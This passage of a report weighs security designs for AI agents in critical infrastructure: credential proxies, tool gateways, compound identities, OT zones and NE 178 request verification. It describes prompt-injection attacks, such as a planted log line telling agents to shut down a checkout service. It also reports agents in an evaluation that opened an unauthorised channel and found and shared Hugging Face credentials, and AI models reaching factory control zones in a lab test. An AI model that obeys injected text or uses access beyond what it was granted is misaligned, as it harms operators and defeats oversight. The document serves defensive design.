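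Nine principles follow from this. The model is not a security boundary, and every action must pass through a checked channel. An agent gets only the tools and permissions its task needs, and it cannot exceed the authority of the person who asked. Generated code runs in isolation. Changes should be reversible and open to review, every step should leave a trace, and autonomy has limits. The last principle is to separate the three parts of what Podala Narasimha calls the lethal combination: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and the ability to communicate outside or change something. The water utility's agent has all three, because it reads contractors' comments, sees plant data and sends orders to the crew.

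Seven technical layers put the principles into practice: identity, authorisation, isolation of running code, network, tool gateway, data and secrets, and detection. A governance layer for approvals and budgets applies across all seven. Podala Narasimha uses an attack on an online shop to show how the layers overlap. An attacker plants a line in a log telling any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero, which would switch the service off. A "reader" agent with no power to change anything reads the log and passes a summary to a separate "planner" agent. If the planner still follows the instruction, the gateway refuses the request because its argument is zero. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the cluster's control software checks the change again and rejects it.

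The second check is a good idea, but the paper's sample rule would miss this case because it applies only to identities in the part of the cluster reserved for agents. The tool servers that carry out the changes run in a different part, under their own identities. Elsewhere the paper specifies that such rules should cover both, so the design is sound despite the incomplete sample. An engineer who copied the sample unchanged would have one barrier instead of the two described in the walkthrough. Podala Narasimha proposes disabling each layer in turn to see whether the next one holds, which would catch this gap, but leaves the test to future work.

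Code written by the agent needs a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. Kubernetes runs applications in containers, which ordinarily share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. One flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. The software gVisor places a substitute kernel between the program and the real one, while Kata Containers runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. In Podala Narasimha's design, the sandbox also holds no credentials, normally has no outside connection and is deleted after the session. Google and Microsoft offer managed sandboxes of this kind for Kubernetes, but a utility using Amazon's service has to install and patch its own.

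The agents can reach only the gateway, the DNS service, and the model. The connection to the model is an unavoidable gap in containment, because whatever enters an agent's context goes to the company that runs the model, and only contracts govern what happens to it there.

An agent's autonomy depends on the type of action and where the agent is working. In a live system, it may read freely and propose changes for a person to review. It needs approval to make a change directly, and each approval covers only that exact call and expires. It may not delete anything. In a development system, the same agent can make changes without approval. After repeated failed repairs, circuit breakers pass the problem to a person. This addresses the endless restarts that Podala Narasimha considers the most likely harm in practice.

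Organisations are supposed to widen an agent's autonomy one class of action at a time as evidence builds up, but the paper doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. This is a serious omission for a water utility because, as the earlier arithmetic showed, even a clean record over 1,000 work orders is weak evidence.

Podala Narasimha acknowledges taking no measurements. The table that matches ten threats to the layers is based on the author's own assessment, and the paper gives no figures for attacks stopped, delay or cost.

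### Nine agents at a health-care company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the only one of the three designs with agents doing real work. Nine agents did development, operations and security work at a health-care technology company. They ran on virtual machines in Google's cloud, using OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives agents unrestricted use of the command line.

The architecture has four layers. The outermost is kernel isolation with gVisor. According to Maiti, this adds 20 to 40% overhead to file reads and 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to respond.

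The next layer is a credential proxy, a small program that runs beside each agent and holds its passwords and keys. The agent sends a request to the proxy without a key. The proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere, but can send requests through the proxy until the takeover ends. The proxy therefore also limits the rate, size and destination of requests.

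A third layer limits outgoing traffic to a list of approved destinations for each type of agent. Even if an agent follows an injected instruction to send patient data to an attacker's web address, the transfer fails. Stolen data can still leave through an approved destination. The list for research and development agents includes GitHub, where anyone can publish a file, so the proxy would also have to check what those agents send there.

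The innermost layer, prompt integrity, works on the text the model reads. The framework wraps each message in a trusted label giving its sender and channel, marks outside content as untrusted, and gives the agent five written rules, such as not treating quoted text as commands. Maiti calls this the most brittle layer because it relies on the model to follow instructions. Another weakness is that the five rules sit in a configuration file that, by Maiti's own description, an OpenClaw agent can edit.

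The abstract presents all four layers as deployed, but the body of the paper describes the full system as a migration target. The agents ran on a series of three virtual machine images, each more secure than the last.

| Control | 3 February 2026 | 16 February | 9 March | Planned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | None | Blocks all but remote login | Also logs outgoing traffic | Rules for each agent |
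| Credentials | Exposed in a start-up file | In a file with restricted access | Same | Held by a proxy |
| Outgoing traffic | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Filtered by domain name | Approved list for each agent |
| Isolation | None | None | Multi-user setup | gVisor |
| Audit logging | None | None | Firewall and network logs | Central logs |
| Prompt integrity | None | None | Written rules | Full framework |
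| Check for configuration drift | None | None | None | Automated audit |

The most protective controls are all in the last column. The third image had only one part of the prompt-integrity layer, the written rules, which depend more on the model's cooperation than the other parts do.

Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, but the first and third images are 34 days apart. Ninety days from the first image would end in early May, but the paper is dated March. The table lists controls that were present, so it can't show whether attacks became less successful from one image to the next.

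The only real measurement is an audit on 11 March, two days after the third image, which found four serious problems on three of the nine machines. One machine had 12 keys exposed in a start-up file, and another had an exposed key for the service that runs the model. On two machines, every user could read a configuration file full of credentials. The company fixed all four problems the same day, but some medium-severity findings stayed open. The other six machines had nothing above low severity.

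These findings seem inconsistent with the table, in which credentials had moved to restricted files by 16 February. Either some machines had not received the newer images or someone had undone the change. Both are examples of configuration drift. Maiti lists this as a threat, but none of the three images included a check for it. This may be the paper's most useful result for a utility, because the protections on a machine can differ from those in the design document within weeks.

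The auditor was an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines, which made it the most valuable target. Maiti suggests separating the power to scan from the power to repair, or using ordinary scanning software instead.

Maiti matches the architecture against eleven case studies from a red-team exercise in which Natalie Shapira and colleagues attacked OpenClaw agents in a laboratory. Maiti claims coverage of all eleven in the abstract and nine in the conclusion, but the paper's table shows eight. Of the other three, one is partially covered, one is out of scope, and one describes agents helping each other, which needs no defence. Maiti reports no attack-success rates for the fleet, so the paper doesn't show how well the architecture would stop the eight attacks in practice.

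### Arguments and measurements

| | Five-plane | Kubernetes | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Tallam | Podala Narasimha | Maiti |
| Trust boundary | Around the reasoning plane, with the agent outside | Around the cluster's control software, gateway and policy engines | Around the agent's container, except for the prompt layer |
| Main assumption | Agent frameworks expose all seven points | The attacker already controls the agent | Attackers can manipulate the agent's text but not the infrastructure |
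| What the design enforces | Rules on plans, sessions and chains of authority | Rules on tool arguments, network routes, code and approvals | Isolation, hidden credentials and approved destinations |
| What the author tested | The policy engine, in simulation | Nothing | The configuration of nine machines |

None of the three authors measured how often attacks on a real agent succeed with the architecture in place. Other researchers have measured this for a gate that checks each tool call, the part that the Kubernetes and five-plane designs share. Several used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks such as banking and email while exposed to hidden instructions meant to redirect it.

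*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that Progent, which checks the name and arguments of every call against fixed rules, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The agent completed slightly fewer tasks when it was not under attack (76.3%, down from 79.4%) but more when it was (61.3%, up from 54.0%). *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks raised task success in some cases by blocking calls that would have silently corrupted a database and made the task impossible to finish.

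*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into gates and tests them with two models. Without a gate, attacks on the banking tasks succeeded 46.5% of the time with one model and 44.1% with the other. With the gate, neither model had any successful attacks. But the benchmark counts only the goals its designers set for the attacker. *NOMOS* also reports attacks outside that count: injected payments still went to payees the user already knew, and deletions ordered by the attacker ran in nine test cases. The rules allowed these actions, a gap similar to the one with the free-text note on the pump 2 order.

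A defense that stops every attack may also block legitimate work. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), full enforcement blocked requests according to labels on their source. This cut attack success from 18.5% to zero over 750 attack trials, but it also blocked every legitimate request from a user or a tool for a privileged action. A utility reading such results should ask what share of ordinary work got through.

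The case for putting protections outside the model is therefore fairly strong for office software. The larger architectures around the gate rest mostly on argument. Some of these arguments are good and need no experiment to support them, such as the point that an agent cannot leak a password it never receives.

None of the three designs has run on physical equipment. Tallam used simulated components, Podala Narasimha worked on paper, and Maiti's agents ran on cloud machines with no pump or medical device attached. This matters because the designs generally treat refusing an action as the safe response when a component fails or a rule is unclear. Refusing a work order is usually safe, since the crew can inspect pump 2 tomorrow. But if the utility later lets its agent control the pumps, and the gate fails when the agent asks to stop one, the refusal leaves the pump running and only the float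 switch keeps the water below 4.8 m.

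## How an agent gets permission to act

A gateway can refuse the wrong orders only if it can identify the sender. In the water utility's trace, the gateway first checked a credential that identified the scheduling agent, and every later rule depended on that check. The two quickest ways to give an agent access both undermine this check.

### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

If all the utility's agents shared a single service account, a login meant for software, that account would need every permission that any of the agents needs. The forecasting agent, which only has to read tank levels, could then also open work orders. The log would show the same name for every agent. If one agent misbehaved, the utility would have to lock them all out to stop it.

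Such accounts often rely on a static API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, warns that such a key does not prove identity, because it works for anyone who has a copy. Copies turn up in configuration files and logs, much as they did on the machines in Maiti's audit.

The other shortcut is to run the agent under the manager's login. The agent can then do everything she can, including approve overtime. In an interview, Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax rules this out because nobody can tell the agent's actions from the person's. If the tank overflows one night and the manager says she never opened the order, the log will still show her name.

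Agents may also find credentials that nobody meant them to have. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, set up an unauthorised channel. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They found working Hugging Face credentials and passed access information to each other. Credentials that work for whoever holds them are especially dangerous when agents can find and share them.

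### An identity for each agent

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that developers give each agent its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates. In a typical arrangement, the scaffolding holds a private key, and the utility's registry holds the matching public key along with the agent's name and role. When the agent calls the gateway, the gateway sends a fresh random value. The scaffolding signs the value with the private key, and the gateway checks the signature against the registry. The private key never crosses the network, and an attacker who records a signature can't reuse it, because the next call uses a different value.

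The gateway should refuse any agent or key that is missing from the registry, and the utility should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. Otherwise, identities can outlive their agents, and attackers can exploit the dormant credentials, according to Biometric Update's account of the Kantara Initiative, which studies the risks of digital identity. Kantara also describes "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change but its permissions stay the same.

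Drift is a problem for a utility that rents its model, because the supplier may replace the model overnight while the agent keeps its name, key and permissions. ASD's ACSC recommends attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected code. The utility can do this for the scaffolding on its own servers, but it would need the supplier's help to do it for the model.

Once the gateway has identified the agent, it can issue a token, a temporary credential for a particular task. Thakker treats how long the token lasts and whether the agent can see it as separate decisions. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful, while a credential proxy like the one in Maiti's design keeps the agent from seeing the token. Thakker recommends both. He also warns about refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new short-lived tokens. An agent that holds a refresh token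 in effect holds a long-lived secret.

NIST also lists a protection called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a key so that a copied token doesn't work without the key. The agency's guidance on protecting tokens was still a draft when the August post appeared, but NIST (2026) finalised it on 15 September.

The agencies also want a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call and a new decision on each request, so that stale permissions like those in their customer-support example stop working. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that delayed actions are harder to handle. Suppose the utility's agent queues a work order at noon for the night crew, and the manager withdraws her approval at three. The noon check was correct, but the order still goes out unless the system checks again before releasing it.

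Not all agents let users withdraw permission after granting it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few of the research designs let users edit or revoke existing permissions, although most of the five commercial agents it examined did.

Even a well-identified agent can be a confused deputy. In an example from ASD's ACSC, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. Checking the insider's permissions as well would have stopped this. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires each action to pass two tests at the time of the request, one for the agent's own identity and one for the authority someone else gave it.

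### Microsoft's system for cloud networks

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a system in operation. The authors work at Microsoft, and their system controls what AI agents may do in a cloud network that spans hundreds of data centres, where one badly configured device can cause a regional outage.

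Each request carries a compound identity with three parts: a token from the person who started the task, the agent's own identity, and the execution context, such as the incident under investigation and any time limit. The agent's effective access is the intersection of what each part allows:

E = U ∩ R ∩ C

Here U is the set of actions the person may take, R is the set the agent's role permits, and C is the set the context permits. In the firewall example, deleting the logs is in R but not in U, so it is not in E. Microsoft's formula accounts for context, which Tallam's K* does not, but it covers only one person and one agent rather than a whole chain of delegation.

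An agent's permissions have five layers, each narrower than the one before. In the paper's examples, TopologyService provides information about how the network is connected, and DeviceProxy provides access to its devices.

| Layer | What it controls | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Use of the platform | The actor must belong to a security group |
| Tool | Which services | TopologyService, but not DeviceProxy |
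| Function | Which operations | GetDeviceInfo, but not UpdateConfig |
| Parameter | Which values | No environment that matches a "prod" pattern |
| Execution context | When and how much | Only during an active incident, and at most ten devices |

The team that owns a tool writes its policy as a text file, and a reviewer must approve any change before it takes effect. A central team managed all the policies for the first three months. After the tool teams took over, the median time for a policy change fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. Faster changes also help security somewhat, because a team that expects to wait a week for a permission will be tempted to ask for too much at the start. The authors admit that this approach depends on each tool team knowing enough about security to write a sound policy.

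### One request allowed, one denied

The following example is invented but uses the paper's sample policies. A router in data centre dc2 is dropping traffic, and the engineer handling the incident asks an agent to investigate. The agent calls GetDeviceInfo on TopologyService, and the authorisation engine runs six checks.

1. The engineer's token is fresh and the agent's own identity is valid.
2. The required security-group membership is in place.
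3. The agent's role covers TopologyService.
4. The role covers GetDeviceInfo.
5. The data centre's name begins with "dc2-", which the role's pattern allows.
6. The request belongs to an open incident, the time window has not closed, and one device is within the limit of ten.

The engine allows the request and logs it under both identities. The agent reads the result, concludes that the router has a bad setting, and calls UpdateConfig to correct it. This request passes the first three checks but fails the fourth, because the role permits only reading. The engine denies the request and reports the failed check to the agent. The engineer may well have permission to make this change herself, but the agent can make it only if the role also permits it.

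To get the router fixed, the agent has to hand the job to a playbook, a workflow that engineers have written, reviewed and tested in advance. The playbook runs the same steps in the same order every time, so Microsoft gives it limited write permissions that no agent can hold. Configuration changes need elevated access, which lasts at most eight hours, and an agent can make them only through a playbook. The riskiest production changes need approval from several people, and agents cannot start that process. Thakker recommends a similar split for infrastructure agents, with separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it.

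At the water utility, a playbook for taking pump 2 out of service might start the standby pump, confirm that water is flowing, and only then stop pump 2. An agent could not skip the flow check, but it could still name the wrong pump or pick a bad moment, so the playbook needs to check plant conditions before it starts. Malik and colleagues mention configurable pauses for human review but don't specify which playbooks have them.

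*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), an earlier paper by the same lead author, describes a system that resolved more than 90% of network incidents in well-understood categories without human help. The access-control paper calls it a companion, but the two are hard to reconcile. In the earlier paper, an "execution agent" obtains authorisation and applies fixes, and playbooks change continuously in response to results and human feedback. In the access-control paper, agents cannot write to devices, and playbooks earn trust through review. Perhaps the execution agent only calls playbooks and engineers review every update, but neither paper makes this clear. If updates could skip review, an agent that is not allowed to change a router could still influence how a playbook changes it.

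### Eight months and no unauthorised writes

Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised writes (changes that the policies forbid) in eight months of operation with more than 20 agents and more than 60 playbooks. They report that the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. A check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and the engine blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations.

Most denials came from the parameter layer, when an agent asked for a permitted operation with a value outside the allowed limits. Agents also regularly called tools outside their scope, which the authors attribute to hallucinated capabilities. Many of the 47 attempts may therefore have been mistakes rather than attacks. Denials fell over the period. The authors say this is because agents learned their boundaries, but they describe no training procedure, and the tool teams were rewriting policies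 during the same months.

The volume figures are hard to reconcile. The abstract reports thousands of operations a day, but the results table lists 450 agent operations a day. At that rate, eight months would produce about 109,000 operations, yet the paper counts only 3,558 agent messages and 1,474 playbook executions in "the measurement period". The figures could be consistent if each message triggered about 31 operations and the abstract's figure included ordinary automation, or if the measurement period was much shorter than eight months. The daily volume affects how staff experience the 0.3% error rate, which would mean one or two blocked jobs a day at 450 operations and ten or more at several thousand.

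None of the 1,474 playbook executions produced an unauthorised write, but the true rate could still be above zero. As with the utility's 1,000 clean work orders, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on that rate of about 3/*n* after *n* independent executions without an unauthorised write. For 1,474 executions, the bound is about 0.2%, or one unauthorised write in roughly 500 executions.

That bound assumes the runs are independent, which is doubtful. A playbook does the same thing every time, so a fault in it would probably recur whenever the same conditions did. The 1,474 runs came from about 60 playbooks, an average of some 25 runs each. If any fault belonged to the playbook rather than to the individual run, the sample size would be closer to 60 than to 1,474, and the upper bound would rise to about 5% of playbooks.

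The zero is also little evidence of the agents' judgement, because the system denied them all writes to the core platform and the network devices. An agent that requested the worst possible change every day would have produced the same zero, as long as the engine kept refusing. The result is mainly a test of enforcement. The 47 blocked attempts test enforcement more directly, but even if they were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 6%. The paper counts only detected attempts and doesn't describe a separate search for writes that bypassed the engine.

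The paper's full access matrix lets agents write to monitoring systems and to corporate and development tools, subject to each tool's policy, although another table lists them as read-only. The paper doesn't report how many of those writes agents made or how many were mistaken, which would be better evidence of their judgement. The nearest figure is in the companion paper, where Malik reports that the system applied unnecessary fixes in less than 5% of cases, though all of those fixes could have been authorised.

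### Night work, name patterns and chains of agents

The compound identity requires the person who delegated the task to have an active session, which Malik and colleagues admit is a problem for incidents after hours. The water utility would have this problem every night, because it does much of its pumping when electricity is cheap and the manager is asleep. Leaving her session open until morning would recreate the long-lived credential that the agencies want to eliminate.

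Thakker's advice suggests a better answer, which is to run the utility's scheduling agent under its own identity alone. He recommends this for any agent doing a job for the business, whereas an agent doing a task for one person should carry that person's identity alongside its own. His example of an agent working for the business is one that sorts support tickets, with permission to read the queue but to change only labels and routing. Without a person's permissions in the intersection, however, only the role and the context limit what the scheduling agent can do, so its role at night should be very narrow.

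A second limitation is that the parameter layer only matches text against patterns and does not check what the text refers to. One sample policy blocks changes to any environment matching "prod-.*", which means "prod-" followed by anything. It would stop a change to "prod-west" but not to "production-west". A utility that names its equipment inconsistently, as many do after decades of additions, would have to standardize the names in its asset register before it could rely on such rules.

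The authors also concede that their policies, which apply to one agent at a time, do not fully deal with trust passed between agents. Suppose a diagnostic agent reads a poisoned incident report and concludes that a healthy router needs a restart. A second agent accepts this conclusion and requests the restart playbook with a valid token from an engineer. All the identities and permissions are valid. Tallam's rule for chains would not help either, because the first agent passed on a false conclusion but no permissions.

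Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent can use information in a decision without treating it as permission to act, and that a system should therefore track where information came from. Their survey includes ToolFence, which checks the sources of sensitive values in a tool call. In the router case, such a rule could require the device's name to come from the monitoring system rather than the text of a report. Sources are harder to track once a model has combined several into one summary, and the guarantees depend on accurate labels.

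### NIST's agent identity project

The US government is working on a shared design. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes the results. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al.) proposed a possible NCCoE project on agents and asked for comments. About 650 responses arrived by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed about whether agents need entirely new standards, but more of them preferred to build on existing ones.

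*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and for access to be minimal, temporary and revocable. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, as Microsoft's engine does when it blocks UpdateConfig. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

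The project is at an early stage. NCCoE's official project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives the status as "Soliciting Comments" and still lists a draft project description as future work. The centre has published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example architectures and build details. David Soto, the security chief at Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting", which seems fair for a utility that needs a design to copy.

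Some of the tools such a utility needs are already available. NIST points to OAuth 2.0 for delegating limited access and to SPIFFE for giving software its own identity. It also recommends that organisations first review how they manage identities, because agents will magnify any existing weakness. For the water utility, that would mean finding old contractor accounts and shared passwords before deploying an agent.

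## Where agents sit in an industrial network

An agent with a narrow role can still do harm if it can connect to machines outside that role. According to CISA, most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, so a controller may execute any well-formed command it receives. On such a network, an agent that can connect to a pump controller effectively has permission to run the pump. The water utility therefore has to decide where its agent runs and which machines it can reach, as well as what its role allows.

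### AI uses by Purdue level

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC give examples of AI at each Purdue level. The right-hand column applies those examples to the utility.

| Purdue level | Examples from the agencies | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No model, but the devices supply data for models elsewhere | Tank-level readings |
| 1 | Small, pre-trained predictive models inside controllers, which spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state | The pump controller flags an odd motor current |
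| 2 | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble in SCADA or DCS data | An alert about pump 2 on the control-room screen |
| 3 | Predictive maintenance from historian data, and recommendations to operators | A forecast of when pump 2 will need a new bearing |
| 4 and 5 | Agents and language models for business workflows, and joint analysis of IT and OT data | The scheduling agent |

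The agencies describe this split as typical practice, not a rule, and their table mixes established uses with potential ones. But the split makes good engineering sense. A small predictive model takes a fixed set of numbers and returns another number, so an engineer can test it over most of its working range. It is also fast enough to keep up with the process. The agencies warn that AI may not meet OT's strict timing requirements, and a language model responds far too slowly for a control loop that repeats every few milliseconds.

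Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, which can bypass this arrangement. The utility could place its scheduling agent at level 4 and still buy a pump controller that sends data from level 1 straight to the manufacturer's cloud. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without constant access to the supplier, and to specify in the contract when the operator can switch off the AI features.

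### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control system security, uses zones and conduits to specify which machines may communicate, something Purdue levels don't do. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with seven partner agencies, recommends this model for drawing trust boundaries.

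The water utility might have four zones. The control zone contains the pumps, controllers and SCADA server, the site zone contains the historian, and the business zone contains the agent and the work-order system. The fourth is a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a separate network segment where the plant and office can exchange data without connecting directly to each other. Conduits link the control zone to the site zone, the site zone to the DMZ, and the DMZ to the business zone. No conduit runs from the business zone to the control zone, so a firewall drops anything the agent sends to the SCADA server, regardless of what the agent's role permits. The float switch is in none of the zones because it has no network connection.

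Real networks tend to be messier than their diagrams. NCSC cites an unsecured radio link inside an OT network, which may be missing from the diagram but is still a network edge that an outsider could reach. A utility with a remote tank that reports by radio has this problem.

Each new conduit can also create a dependency. NCSC wants operators to write a business case for every connection and record which outside services the process will rely on. If the utility's pumps waited each evening for a new schedule, an office network failure could interrupt the water supply. CISA recommends that each zone be able to sustain its critical functions by itself, so the pumping station should return to its ordinary set points when no schedule arrives.

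### Sending data out

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer "push-based or brokered architectures" for supplying AI with OT data. In a push-based design, the plant sends data out, and the AI system never connects to the plant network to retrieve it. In a brokered design, an intermediary relays data between the plant and the AI system. The utility could combine both designs.

1. The historian collects tank levels, flows and pump states from the SCADA server.
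2. Every five minutes, an export program in the site zone copies the few values that the agent needs. It leaves out network diagrams and control logic, which the agencies consider valuable to attackers for years.
3. The program sends the values to a staging server in the DMZ, over a conduit that carries plant data only outward.
4. The staging server checks that each value is a number in a plausible range, and logs the transfer.
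5. The agent asks its gateway for the latest values, and the gateway reads them from the staging server. The agent has no account in the plant and no route to it.

The conduit in step 3 could be a firewall or a data diode. A firewall can block every connection that starts outside the plant, but it still lets replies back in, and a mistake in its rules can open the path both ways. A data diode enforces the direction in hardware, typically with a light transmitter at one end of a fibre and only a receiver at the other, so no software error can reverse it. However, the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived.

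The agent therefore has to detect when data stop arriving. Suppose the pumps add a net 100 cubic metres an hour. The tank rises by 1.7 centimetres in five minutes, which hardly matters to a schedule. But if the export fails for four hours and the agent still plans from the last reading of 4.0 m, the tank may already have taken in another 400 cubic metres and reached its 4.8 m limit. The scaffolding should block the agent from planning with readings older than, say, 15 minutes.

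This pattern protects the plant from the agent but does little to protect the agent or the data. A diode passes a false reading from a broken sensor as easily as a true one. The agencies also warn that a model trained on short-lived measurements may retain them, and an outsider can learn a good deal about how a plant runs from a record of its flows and pressures.

The work-order system is another serious gap. An order to disconnect the float switch goes from the business zone to a technician without being inspected by any firewall between zones. A utility that maps its conduits should include this one. The limits on outgoing traffic in Maiti's design wouldn't block the order, since the work-order system is an approved destination. Only the gateway's rule against orders on protective devices, or an alert technician, would stop it.

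### Bringing a proposal back

The agent's pump schedule still has to get into the SCADA system. The simplest method is for an operator to read it and enter the set points in the control room. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly suggest that when AI only advises, its recommendations go through the plant's existing change-management process. Manual entry works well for one schedule a day, but with hundreds of set points it would be slow and the operator would make typing errors.

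An automated return can follow the NCSC's principle that every connection with OT should start inside OT. After a person approves the schedule, the approval software stores a short record in the DMZ with the pump number, start and stop times, and an expiry time. At a fixed hour, a server in the plant connects to the DMZ, fetches the record and disconnects. The agent never gets a connection into OT, and the server's connection is open for only a few seconds a day. If the utility uses a diode for outgoing data, the fetch needs a separate conduit, because a diode carries data in only one direction.

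The plant has to check any record it fetches, because a record can be unsafe even when the connection was started from inside. The process industries already have a design for such checks. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation technology, publishes recommendations for an "open architecture" that adds monitoring and optimisation software beside the existing control system without altering it. By default, that software can only read. One recommendation, NE 178, describes "verification of request", a procedure for sending advice back to the control system. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* gives the aim as making this return highly automated without endangering the plant's availability or safety.

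Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, built a prototype from published details of the draft. Their example is a water tank with an inlet valve and an outlet valve. Outside software sends the plant a request to shut off the inflow.

1. The software proves its identity to a first server, which checks that it may make requests.
2. The first server tests the request against true-or-false rules that the plant's owner has written.
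3. The servers translate the request into a change to one device. "Close the valve that regulates the water flow into the tank" becomes a new setting for valve 0041.
4. A second server checks whether the plant is ready. It might refuse because staff who must be present are absent.
5. The second server compares the exact change with current readings. In the prototype, it refuses to close the inlet if the water is already below the midpoint between the minimum and maximum thresholds. If a request needs several changes, the server makes all of them or none.
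6. Both servers log every message. The second server reports only to the first, which passes feedback to the outside software.

The prototype accepts only two requests, to open the inlet or to close it, so a request can't carry a harmful note like the one that got through with the pump 2 order. It also hides the valve's network address from the requesting software. According to Valve World Expo, the feedback reports a request's status without revealing how the plant works internally. Microsoft's engine, by contrast, reports which check failed, which helps a well-behaved agent correct its request but would also help an attacker work out the rules.

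According to Pakala and Diedrich, NE 178 calls for efforts to automate step 4 and keep humans out of it, whereas CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop. A utility can satisfy the agencies by making a person's approval a condition in step 2 or 4, though it then loses some of the speed that NE 178 is meant to provide. The agencies' position seems better for a new agent, because NE 178's checks catch requests that break a rule, and a bad pump schedule may break none. The prototype doesn't settle the matter, since it demonstrates a sequence of messages without testing it against attackers.

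### What zero trust changes in a plant

Zones and conduits restrict traffic between groups of machines, but machines inside a zone usually accept each other's requests without checking them. Zero trust requires a check on every request. Many controllers can't do this, so CISA's April 2026 guidance puts the check in front of them. It strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened computer in the DMZ that is the only entrance for remote access and requires more than a password. Where the equipment allows it, operators can also set permissions for individual data points in a controller, so that a program could read the tank level but not change the pump's set point.

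CISA also advises against any direct link between the systems that manage IT accounts and those that manage OT accounts. The agent's key in the utility's business registry should therefore not work inside the plant, and the server that fetches schedules needs its own identity in a separate OT registry. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the office login system could create an account that the pumping station would accept.

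The US National Security Agency's guidance, which NSA lists under 8 October 2026, is mainly for defence networks. ExecutiveGov reports that it calls for continuous verification of users, devices, workflows and communications, and warns that AI in OT brings new attack surfaces. Verifying workflows could be particularly useful with agents, because a pump schedule without a recorded approval would fail the check even if it came from the right server with a valid key. MeriTalk reports that the announcement set no deadline.

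Old equipment limits these protections. A controller that can't verify a signature will execute any command that gets past the jump host, so the plant has little protection beyond that one strong check. The NCSC says that operators should treat obsolete products as untrusted and never use them to implement security controls. It regards segmentation around them as a temporary measure until the owner can replace them. A utility whose controllers last 15 years may rely on that measure for a decade.

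Availability is the other limit. If a plant encrypts its control messages and a certificate expires overnight, the pumps may stop receiving commands. CISA therefore generally prioritizes digital signatures over encryption, because an unencrypted message can still get through when a certificate lapses. It also calls for short-lived, strictly audited emergency accounts that let operators bypass the normal checks. Even a change to a zero-trust policy should go through engineering, safety and operational reviews. A plant that follows this process will probably change its policies more slowly than Microsoft's tool teams do. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon's OT guidance likewise calls for timescales that suit OT. The guidance separates an operational layer from a process control layer.

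At the December event that MeriTalk covered, Justin Chin of Ping Identity suggested running new gateways in monitoring-only mode first, then tightening the rules. This is sensible for connections that operators already depend on. But a new agent has no established work to interrupt, so the utility can enforce the gateway's rules from the first day.

### Booz Allen's laboratory test

In October 2026, the US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published preliminary results from a test of such defences against AI attackers. Its laboratory in Virginia imitated a factory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices in layered zones. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the AI models met all eight objectives. One run took just over 16 minutes from breaching the perimeter to acting inside the control zone. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες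 επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the company used two unnamed models and that people approved every exploit and every action with a physical effect.

Firewalls, segmentation and endpoint protection (security software on individual computers) delayed or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in another run a motor's local-control setting prevented a remote start. The models often found another method or route. The barriers can't be ranked without a count of how often each one held, but the motor setting deserves attention because it works at the equipment itself and doesn't require anyone to detect an intruder.

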